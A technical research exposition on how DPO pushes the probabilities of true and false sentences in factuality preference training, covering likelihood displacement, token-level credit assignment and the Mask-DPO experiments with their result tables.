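At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero, so the model-implied probability of winning is 50% for every response. DPO therefore first raises the log-ratios of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers those of responses that win less than half, regardless of how many true sentences they contain. For a finite dataset, Kim and colleagues replace the true probability that $y$ wins with the share of its comparisons that it won.

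Their theorem concerns whole responses, but the gradient formula gives a similar rule for the direct push on a sentence. Suppose the same sentence opens $n$ responses to one prompt, so that its context never changes, and let $P_i$ be the model's estimate that the response containing it wins pair $i$. The push is $\beta(1-P_i)$ upwards if that response won and $\beta P_i$ downwards if it lost. These add up to

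$$\text{net push} = \beta\, n\,\big(\text{share of pairs won} - \text{average } P_i\big)$$

If responses containing a true fact win 40% of their pairs, DPO initially pushes the fact's probability down, because the model's estimate of their win rate starts at 50%. The push stops once the estimate reaches 40%, and lowering the probabilities of the errors around the fact can be enough to reach that point.

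Under some conditions, DPO can initially penalise a true fact and then correct the mistake. Suppose a true fact adds 1 to a response's reward and a recurring error subtracts 3, while every opponent has a reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with only the fact wins 73% of the time and one with both wins 12%. If the error accompanies the fact 54% of the time, responses with the fact win 40% overall, so DPO at first makes the model less likely to state the fact. If the model has one adjustable number for the fact and one for the error, only a positive number for the fact fits the pairs where it appears without the error, and the other pairs then require a large negative number for the error. By the end of training the numbers are +1 and −3, so the model has learned correct credit assignment from whole-response labels.

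But if the fact never appears without the error, the data determine only the sum of the two numbers, −2. Gradient descent starting from zero would split that sum equally and assign −1 to the true fact.

The strongest version of the averaging argument treats training as regression, in which the model separates a fact from the statements that usually accompany it. This requires the same fact to appear alongside different statements, and one pair per question does not provide that.

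The theorem also leaves out an effect that averaging across questions needs, which is that training on one response changes the probability of others. In the theorem, a response that never appears in the data keeps its old probability. Real models use the same weights for different responses, and when Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more probable.

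### DPO as learning the value of each token

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general case for credit assignment. It treats writing a response as a series of decisions, rather than as one choice as in the original DPO derivation. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each token has a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the total reward of each response.

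Two further quantities describe the future. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after choosing token $a$ and continuing as well as possible, and $V^*(s)$ is the corresponding value of the text before that choice. Both include the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the optimal model $\pi^*$, the paper derives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

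Beta times a token's log-ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change the token makes to $V^*$, the value of continuing optimally from the text so far. When these terms are added over a whole response, each intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the only $V^*$ left is that of the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so this term cancels when they are compared, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

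Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions and optimal $Q$-functions correspond one to one in this setting, under mild assumptions. They also prove that a model's log-ratios can represent any per-token reward consistent with the preference formula, up to adjustments that leave both the preferences and the best model unchanged. Both responses must start from the same prompt and end with the end-of-text token.

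DPO's form therefore allows it to raise the probability of a true sentence that appears in a rejected response, but training won't necessarily find that solution. In the worked pair, a model that adjusted each sentence's probability according to its truth had exactly the same loss as one that raised or lowered all the sentences in a response together. The 2024 paper acknowledges that how close the learned values come to the true ones depends on the training data.

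The $V^*$ terms also mean that ideal credit assignment would depend on how a sentence affects the rest of the response, as well as on whether it is true. Suppose a biography correctly mentions an obscure novel that the model knows too little about to continue safely. The sentence earns a positive reward but lowers the expected reward for what follows, so its log-ratio could be negative even in a perfectly trained model. That is sensible if the aim is the best total score, but not if the aim is to keep the true fact. A sentence label records only whether the sentence itself is true.

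The evidence that DPO learns such values in practice is thin. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, someone asks for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 in an interview and is offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 for a management position and coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens, even those between the errors, kept much the same colours.

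They present this as a qualitative result that needs larger studies. The task is also easier than checking a biography, because the prompt contains the post that the altered summary contradicts. A model writing about a scientist from memory has no such text to compare against, and its errors are usually more plausible than a salary offer several times what the applicant asked for.

### Whether the learned reward carries over to other wordings

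Averaging and credit assignment both require that changing the probability of one statement also affects its paraphrases. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this by comparing two ways of scoring responses. An implicit reward model scores a response as beta times the log-ratio, as DPO does. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of the response into a score. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

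In a controlled experiment, researchers used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones, marked as rejected. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored only about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases almost exactly backwards.

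The cause is competition between tokens. After "Yo-Yo Ma was", a sentence can continue with "born in Paris" or "a native of Paris". Raising the probability of "born" lowers the probability of "a", although both continuations state the same fact. Razin and colleagues derive this effect for a simplified case in which training changes only the model's last layer, but the experiments trained all the weights. Kim and colleagues saw the probability of a similar response rise along with that of the preferred one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the derivation, since similar responses often share words, and the probability of shared words rises in both.

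In factuality training, upward and downward pushes on one fact may therefore fail to cancel if the wording differs. An upward push on one wording may even lower another. The near-total reversal is probably an extreme case, because eight fixed responses offer far less variety than thousands of sampled biographies. In a more realistic test with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit reward models trained on general chat were again less robust than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so they do learn something general.

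A reward that ranks responses correctly does not necessarily produce a model that writes correct ones. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but generated no valid routes. A DPO-trained model might likewise rank truthful biographies higher but be unable to write them.

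### How much data whole-response labels require

Reinforcement learning theory calls the two kinds of label outcome supervision, which gives one judgement for a complete sequence of steps (a trajectory), and process supervision, which gives one for every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenges the common belief that outcome supervision is much harder to learn from.

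Suppose a learner sees $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, collected by some existing policy (a rule for choosing actions, which here is a language model), along with only the total reward of each. It fits a reward function $\hat r$ so that the predicted step rewards add up to the observed totals. The theorem bounds the error when the learner uses this function to estimate the expected reward of a different policy $\pi$:

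$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate. $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The important term is $C_{sa}$, the coverage condition, which is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often the old policy did. The data needed for process supervision also grows with $C_{sa}$, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcomes are no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. Earlier analyses had used the ratio for complete trajectories, which can be exponentially larger.

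The proof relies on different paths meeting. Suppose a robot can reach the same doorway by many routes. A learner might overestimate the rewards before the doorway and underestimate those after it, so that the errors cancel on one route. Its totals for other routes through the doorway would then be wrong, so large errors cannot go undetected.

In text, the state includes every earlier token, so two different openings can never lead to the same state, and by the end of a response the state contains nearly the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues accept that for ordinary token-level language models their condition "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability", the ratio they wanted to avoid. If training makes each of 35 statements in a biography 1.2 times as probable, the ratio for the whole biography is about 590. The amount of data the bound requires grows in proportion to this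 ratio.

They extend the result to preference pairs and to DPO, but factuality pairs don't fit the other assumptions well:

- The theorem needs independent pairs drawn from the reference model. FactTune reuses each biography in nine pairs, and other teams keep only the extreme responses.
- A response's reward must be the sum of its step rewards. Factual precision is an average, so the two give the same ranking only when responses are equally long.
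- Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which near-ties are close to coin tosses. A program that always prefers the higher score breaks this rule.

The last mismatch is a problem because the DPO bound contains an extra factor $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the range of possible total rewards. For the formula to give the better response a 99% chance of being preferred, the rewards must differ by 4.6, which makes the factor about 45,000. The bound is an upper limit on the error, and real training may do far better, but such a loose bound gives little reason to expect offline factuality pairs to work as well as sentence labels.

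Later work shows that learning from outcomes takes more data than learning from step rewards, even when the coverage condition holds. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning from outcomes requires on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. This is a factor of $H$ more than step rewards require. The hard cases in their proof have only two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra factor comes purely from combining many rewards into one number. They obtain a similar guarantee for pairwise preferences.

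Learning can take far more data if the overall judgement isn't a sum. Ren and Xie show that when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. For $H = 35$, that is about 34 billion. A judge who approved only biographies with no false statements would be using this kind of rule. Scoring by factual precision at least gives partial credit.

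Collecting new data during training does not always remove the gap either. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from outcomes under suitable coverage. But it also constructs a problem with only two steps where outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback as the dimension of the reward function grows.

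The practical case for outcome supervision is that step labels take a lot of work to collect. In mathematics, a program can easily check a final answer, but a person has to read through the working. For most factuality pairs, outcome supervision doesn't avoid any labelling work, because the scorer has already labelled their claims.

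## What happens to probabilities during DPO training

DPO pushes down the probability of a true sentence in a rejected response, but its final probability can only be found by measuring it. Researchers have mostly tracked the probabilities of whole responses. They usually find that rejected responses become less probable during DPO, and often that preferred responses do too.

### Preferred responses that become less probable

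Several teams reported such falls in 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers the loss but, averaged over the pairs in the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Any probability the preferred response loses goes to other responses. This displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as ones that mean the opposite.

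Razin and colleagues tested for the effect in a minimal setting, where models had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs. The last column ignores differences in capitalisation and leading spaces, which turn the same word into separate tokens.

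| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | no, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, maybe, no, never |

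The size of the drop does not reliably indicate the harm. Llama's "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but the tokens with notable gains were other spellings of yes. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as preferring "No" over "Never". Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with a single prompt and one-token responses, and also in models without that fine-tuning.

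Displacement is benign if "born in Paris" loses probability to "a native of Paris" and catastrophic if it loses probability to "born in London". Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where few responses are correct. Displacement is probably catastrophic less often for factual sentences, because a sentence about someone's birth has many acceptable wordings, even though only one year is correct.

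In a more realistic experiment from the same paper, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe request from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Refusal rates on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. These pairs were on-policy, as most factuality pairs are, so sampling from the model being trained does not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, since DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models.

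Whole responses outside the training set also become less probable. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with ranked answers. On the UltraFeedback test set, the probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell on average. If factuality training behaves the same way, it could lower the probability of true sentences that appear in no training pair.

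More recent work has confirmed the effect. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, preferred responses gained probability early in DPO but lost a good deal of it after step 1,000, so the problem might not appear in a short run. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect in GRPO, where correct answers may gain very little probability or even lose some. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

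### Why similar responses fall together

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. To make one token more likely relative to another, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, which may include their meaning.

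In an invented example, each token has a list of two numbers, the first for negation and the second for an unrelated feature. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 1), so "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). A small step in that direction changes the logits in proportion to −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which reduces the loss, but the logit for "No" falls and the logit for "Yes" rises. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which raises the logit for "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

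For whole responses, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a formula that separates the two influences on each response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected response with respect to the model's weights. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

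where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The squared terms are the direct pushes. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is the spill-over from one response to the other through the weights they share, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the preferred response becomes less probable. The gap between the responses still doesn't shrink, because its change is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

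Yang and colleagues calculated the inner product for Llama 3-8B on the UltraFeedback test set, before DPO, and found it positive in 71.4% of pairs. In those pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one, though not always by enough to outweigh the direct increase. Their method, DPO-Shift, therefore multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor slightly below one. With a factor of 0.95, perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for ordinary DPO, which means the typical probability per token was about 22% instead of 5%. But at that setting Llama scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, compared with 6.51 for ordinary DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored the same with both methods. Other factors gave small gains. Evidently, a model can still produce decent output after the probability of good responses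 has fallen a lot. Yang and colleagues also show that their factor tends to make the model separate the two responses less well.

One early suspected cause of the fall in preferred responses' probability was training on pairs that differ in only a few words. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) saw this fall when the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, was small. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred response's log-ratio drops below zero. Gu and colleagues later compared it with masking on factual questions.

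Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of responses that differ in one token in the middle. The probabilities of the tokens before the difference don't change, the probability of the preferred response's version of the differing token rises, and the probabilities of the identical tokens after it fall. They fall because a token's gradient is larger when its probability is lower. If the model gives the next shared word a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one, DPO pushes its logit up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.2 in the second. The contexts are nearly the same, so both pushes act on nearly the same weights, and the net effect is downward. In an experiment with GPT-2 small on labelling the sentiment of tweets, the preferred answer gained probability when the two answers were single words. It lost probability when both continued with "sentiment", and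 lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

A true sentence that appears in both biographies, after a point where they differ, can lose probability in the same way. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a similar case in GRPO, where a single reward for a whole trajectory penalised tokens nearly identical to those of a correct attempt.

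Edit distance turned out not to predict displacement in ordinary data. Razin and colleagues instead propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Three models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. In all three, sets with higher scores caused more severe displacement, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring sets the preferred responses gained probability. Sets chosen by edit distance showed no such pattern.

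The score also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. If all these inner products had the same value $c$, a pair with lengths $L_w$ and $L_l$ would score $c\,L_w(L_l - L_w)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. This is worrying for factuality training, where the preferred response is often shorter and both responses usually come from the same model and cover the same subject. Limiting the difference in length, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does, should help.

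Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data to prevent this. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the rate fell again. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less. Keeping 5% of a dataset the size of FactTune's biography set would leave about 650 pairs. Filtering also doesn't take truth into account, so the remaining pairs may still have true sentences in their rejected responses. It reduces spill-over between the two responses, whereas masking removes the direct effect of training on particular sentences.

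### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the two responses in each pair and, for 500 of the prompts, those of rephrased responses, answers to other questions and random text. Nearly everything they tracked became less probable during DPO. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred response. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

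They explain this by a "squeezing effect". Pushing down one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most probable token gains most. Suppose that a model is unsure of a person's birth year and that a rejected response gives a year the model finds very unlikely. One large downward step, with no upward push to balance it, has this effect:

| Year | Before | After |
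|---|---|---|
| 1950 (false, the model's favourite) | 70% | 80% |
| 1951 (true) | 20% | 14% |
| 1952 (false) | 9% | 6% |
| 1960 (false, pushed down) | 1% | 0.2% |

The true year loses probability even though the training step lowers the probability of a false sentence. If the rejected response had given 1950 instead, the same step would have raised the true year from 20% to 28%. This is one reason to train on the model's own samples, where the errors are more often among its most probable answers. Masking would not change either result, because training would still lower the probability of false sentences in rejected responses.

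Razin and colleagues later showed that squeezing does not fully explain displacement. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs the squeeze, so that token cannot lose probability. Displacement in that setting requires the hidden embeddings to change during training. Long responses are more complicated because, after the two responses first differ, an upward push in one and a downward push in the other act in different contexts and don't cancel exactly.

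Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one starts out less unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than those from the ordinary procedure 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. The drawback for factuality is that this would first train the model on the false sentences in the rejected responses.

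### Direct push and spill-over for a single sentence

Yuan and colleagues' formula extends to sentences. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of one sentence's log-probability, and let $g^w_i$ and $g^l_j$ be those of the sentences in the preferred and rejected responses. After a small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(s) \approx C\Big[\sum_i \langle g_s, g^w_i\rangle - \sum_j \langle g_s, g^l_j\rangle\Big]$$

If $s$ is a true sentence in the rejected response, the second sum includes $\langle g_s, g_s\rangle = \|g_s\|^2$. This term is the direct push, and all the other terms are spill-over. Masking removes the direct push and the spill-over from other masked sentences. The true sentences in the preferred response and the false ones in the rejected response still affect $s$.

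Return to the worked pair, with eight true and two false sentences in the preferred response and four true and six false in the rejected one. Set $\|g_s\|^2$ to 1 and invent some values for the inner products:

| Inner product with each other sentence | Change under DPO | Change with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in the same response, 0.1 in the preferred one | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 in both | −0.9 | +0.2 |

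Masking helps in both rows, but the true sentence in the first row still loses probability because it has more in common with the false sentences around it than with the preferred response. That seems plausible for sentences that share a context.

The rephrased responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiments give a rough idea of the two effects in real models. None of the rephrasings appeared in training, so any change in their probability was spill-over. Rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, and the rejected responses themselves lost it faster still, as expected from the direct push. True sentences in rejected responses therefore probably lose probability under DPO, and masking probably prevents only part of the loss. But this is an inference from whole responses, and a response's total probability can hide very different changes in its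 sentences.

### Measuring four groups of sentences

None of these studies records log-probabilities separately for true and false sentences. Yuan and colleagues' token-by-token analysis comes closest, but it separates shared words from differing ones.

The missing measurement would be fairly cheap, because masking already requires the labels. At regular intervals during training, one would compute the log-ratio of every labelled sentence in its original context, divide it by the number of tokens, and average it within four groups:

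| Group | Direct push under DPO | Direct push with masking |
|---|---|---|
| True, preferred response | up | up |
| False, preferred response | up | none |
| True, rejected response | down | none |
| False, rejected response | down | down |

Both runs would use the same data and starting model. It would be important to compare true and false sentences with similar initial probabilities, because uncertain tokens get larger updates. A third run with random masking as a control would show whether the labels matter. Labelled responses to held-out questions would also help, because any change in the probabilities of their sentences would be spill-over from training on other questions.

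If Gu and colleagues' explanation is right, true sentences in rejected responses should lose probability under DPO and keep most of it with masking. If their probability falls almost as far in both runs, spill-over causes most of the drop, and any benefit from masking must come from something else. If it hardly falls even under DPO, the problem masking is meant to solve is small.

A sentence's probability can fall without the model becoming less likely to state the fact, because the model may now favour another wording. To check, one could also track a false copy of each true sentence, with the key detail changed, such as a different birth year, and a few paraphrases of both versions. If the true versions lose probability relative to the false ones, the displacement is catastrophic in Razin and colleagues' sense. If both fall together, the model may only have changed its phrasing.

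## The Mask-DPO experiments

Gu and colleagues trained one model with ordinary DPO and one with masking, then scored each model's answers to new questions. They did not measure how the probabilities of true and false sentences changed. The masked model scored much higher with the annotator that had supplied the training labels, and slightly higher on FActScore.

### From 32 responses to one pair

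Mask-DPO needs a list of factual questions and a reference document for each. One question asks what a hei-tiki is (a Māori neck pendant). The model answers each question 32 times, with no other instructions. It samples each token from the 40 most probable ones at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely to be chosen.

An annotator called ANAH-v2 then labels every sentence of every response. Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, built it from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They began with *ANAH* (2024), a dataset of about 12,000 sentence labels that people had helped to produce. Successive versions of the annotator labelled more text, until the training set held about 822,000 sentences. The finished annotator, which gave the right label to about 90% of the sentences in a test, works in three steps:

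1. It decides whether the sentence contains a checkable fact. If not, the label is "No Fact".
2. It extracts the relevant points from the reference document.
3. It compares the sentence with those points. The label is "No Hallucination" if they agree, "Contradictory" if they conflict, and "Unverifiable" if the document offers no evidence either way.

Mask-DPO reduces the four labels to two, counting "No Fact" and "No Hallucination" sentences as true and the other two kinds as false. A sentence such as "I hope this helps" therefore counts as true in training, and a correct statement counts as false if the document leaves it out. For example, the document for the hei-tiki question is a single paragraph that doesn't explain how carvers shape the stone, so an accurate sentence about that would count as false.

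Each response's score is its share of true sentences. The highest-scoring of the 32 responses becomes the preferred response in a pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. A filter then removes the pair if the two responses are the same, if the preferred one has no true sentence, or if the rejected one has no false sentence. In the last two cases, masking would leave one of the responses with no sentences to learn from.

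The annotator has to label about 257,000 responses to the 8,046 training questions, but training uses at most 16,092 of those responses. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) criticises Mask-DPO for needing fine-grained labels and for its training overhead. However, ranking the 32 responses to each question already requires a label for every sentence, so the mask needs no extra annotation.

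### The masked loss on the ten-sentence pair

Let $a_i = 0$ mean that sentence $i$ counts as true and $a_i = 1$ that it counts as false. With $\rho$ for a sentence's log-ratio, as before, the loss uses two partial sums:

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a^w_i = 0} \rho(s^w_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a^l_j = 1} \rho(s^l_j)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[M_w - M_l]\big)\Big]$$

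Mask-DPO differs from DPO only in replacing each response's full log-ratio with a partial sum. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) objects that the method doesn't fully account for how the masked sentences, which stay in the text as context, affect learning.

In the ten-sentence pair, $M_w$ has eight terms, $M_l$ has six, and the remaining six sentences drop out. Earlier, two very different sets of changes to this pair gave the same DPO loss. With beta at 0.1, the masked loss separates them:

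| | Sentences move together | Sentences move according to truth |
|---|---|---|
| DPO margin | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Masked margin | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Masked loss | 0.24 | 0.07 |

In the first column, the eight true sentences of the preferred response contribute 8 × 0.5 = 4 and the six false ones of the rejected response contribute 6 × (−1.5) = −9. The difference is 13, so the margin is 1.3. The masked loss is lower in the second column, which is the outcome factuality training is meant to produce. But the loss depends only on the 14 sentences that remain after masking, so it wouldn't change if the two false sentences in the preferred response became twice as probable.

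Masking also changes how strongly training affects the remaining sentences. When all sentences have moved together, the coefficient on each one is 0.021 with the mask and 0.012 without it, because masking makes the margin smaller and the weight therefore decreases more slowly. A masked run could therefore move the model further from the reference model than an unmasked run with identical settings. Gu and colleagues used identical settings, with three passes over the data, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 5e-6, for a total of fewer than 380 updates. Trying several values of beta in the unmasked run would show whether the slower decrease in weight explains part of the difference.

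### With and without the mask

In the main experiment, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs and tested it on 177 questions about topics absent from the training set. They scored the answers with both ANAH-v2 and FActScore, and by default averaged the scores over five repetitions for the models they trained. In the table, the sentence counts appear to be totals over the 177 questions, and the claim counts appear to be averages per response.

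| | Untrained | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true sentences (ANAH-v2) | 49.19% | 68.44% | 77.53% |
| True sentences | 461 | 446.6 | 547.6 |
| False sentences | 476 | 206.0 | 161.4 |
| Factual precision (FActScore) | 19.43% | 23.43% | 25.56% |
| Supported claims per response | 5.95 | 5.71 | 5.90 |
| Unsupported claims per response | 21.29 | 18.98 | 18.59 |

Ordinary DPO provides about two-thirds of the total improvement on either measure, with 19 of the 28 points on ANAH-v2 and 4 of the 6 on FActScore. So the wrong pushes don't prevent DPO from working, which fits the argument that many of them cancel across pairs. Masking adds another 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and 2.1 on FActScore.

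The 9.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions. If the sentences were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points. Sentences from the same response are not independent, so the actual standard error is larger, but probably not several times larger.

The sentence counts loosely fit the original claim about DPO. If DPO suppresses true sentences and reinforces false ones, the unmasked model should write fewer true sentences and more false ones than the masked model, and it did. The two differences affect the score about equally. Matching the masked model on either count alone would have brought the unmasked model's score to about 73%.

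But the DPO model wrote only 14 fewer true sentences than the untrained model's 461, or about 3% fewer. If DPO suppresses true sentences, the effect on what the model writes is weak. The masked model wrote 87 more than the untrained model, but this number is unstable. In another masked run, with training responses sampled at a temperature of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the model wrote 733 true sentences with nearly the same precision, 76.0%. A small change in temperature thus went with a difference of 185 true sentences, much more than the 101 that separate the masked and unmasked models. The number of true sentences depends heavily on answer length, so the share of sentences that are true is better evidence than the count.

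The masked model wrote 19% more true sentences than the untrained one, but about the same number of supported claims per response (5.90 against 5.95). Some of the additional sentences may contain no facts. The loss encourages such sentences, since it raises their probability in preferred responses and never directly lowers it in rejected ones. Counting the "No Fact" labels before and after training would show whether they do, but the published results merge them with the "No Hallucination" labels.

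The two scoring methods differ not only on the size of the gain but also, by a wide margin, on how much of an answer is wrong. The masked model's average answer has about four sentences, of which ANAH-v2 labels 0.9 false. FActScore labels 18.6 claims in the same answer unsupported. If all of these claims were in the false sentences, each false sentence would contain about 20 of them. FActScore must therefore be labelling many claims unsupported in sentences that ANAH-v2 does not label false.

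Even the smaller gain depends on how the scores are averaged. FActScore averages over responses, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the claims gives 21.8% for the untrained model, 23.1% for DPO and 24.1% for Mask-DPO, so by this measure the mask adds about one point.

Gu and colleagues did not compare their mask with one that removes the same number of sentences at random. The ablation therefore shows that the masked version works better, at least as measured by ANAH-v2, but not how much of the improvement comes from masking the right sentences and how much from a weaker penalty overall.

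### Biographies

Gu and colleagues also tested the model on 183 prompts asking for biographies, a task absent from its factuality training, and scored the results with FActScore:

| | Precision | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.29% | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| The same, after FactTune | 37.97% | 15.93 | 23.97 |
| The same, after Mask-DPO | 39.39% | 12.16 | 15.24 |
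| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 40.47% | 23.58 | 31.59 |

Mask-DPO halved the number of unsupported claims. ANAH-v2, the annotator used in training, had no part in the scoring, so any bias it has towards the trained model can't explain the improvement. The biographies also shrank from 48 claims to 27 and lost 28% of their supported claims. The trained model's precision is close to that of a model almost nine times its size, but the larger model's biographies contain nearly twice as many supported claims.

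FactTune's precision is only 1.4 points lower than Mask-DPO's, and it keeps nearly all of the supported claims. Mask-DPO removes about nine more unsupported claims per biography than FactTune, but it also removes about four more supported ones, so which model is better depends on how much a reader minds errors.

Masking is supposed to reduce the loss of true content, but there is no unmasked run on the same biographies to compare against. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs might have lost even more supported claims, or fewer. FactTune can't serve as the comparison because it uses different pairs.

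### How the mask compares with other choices

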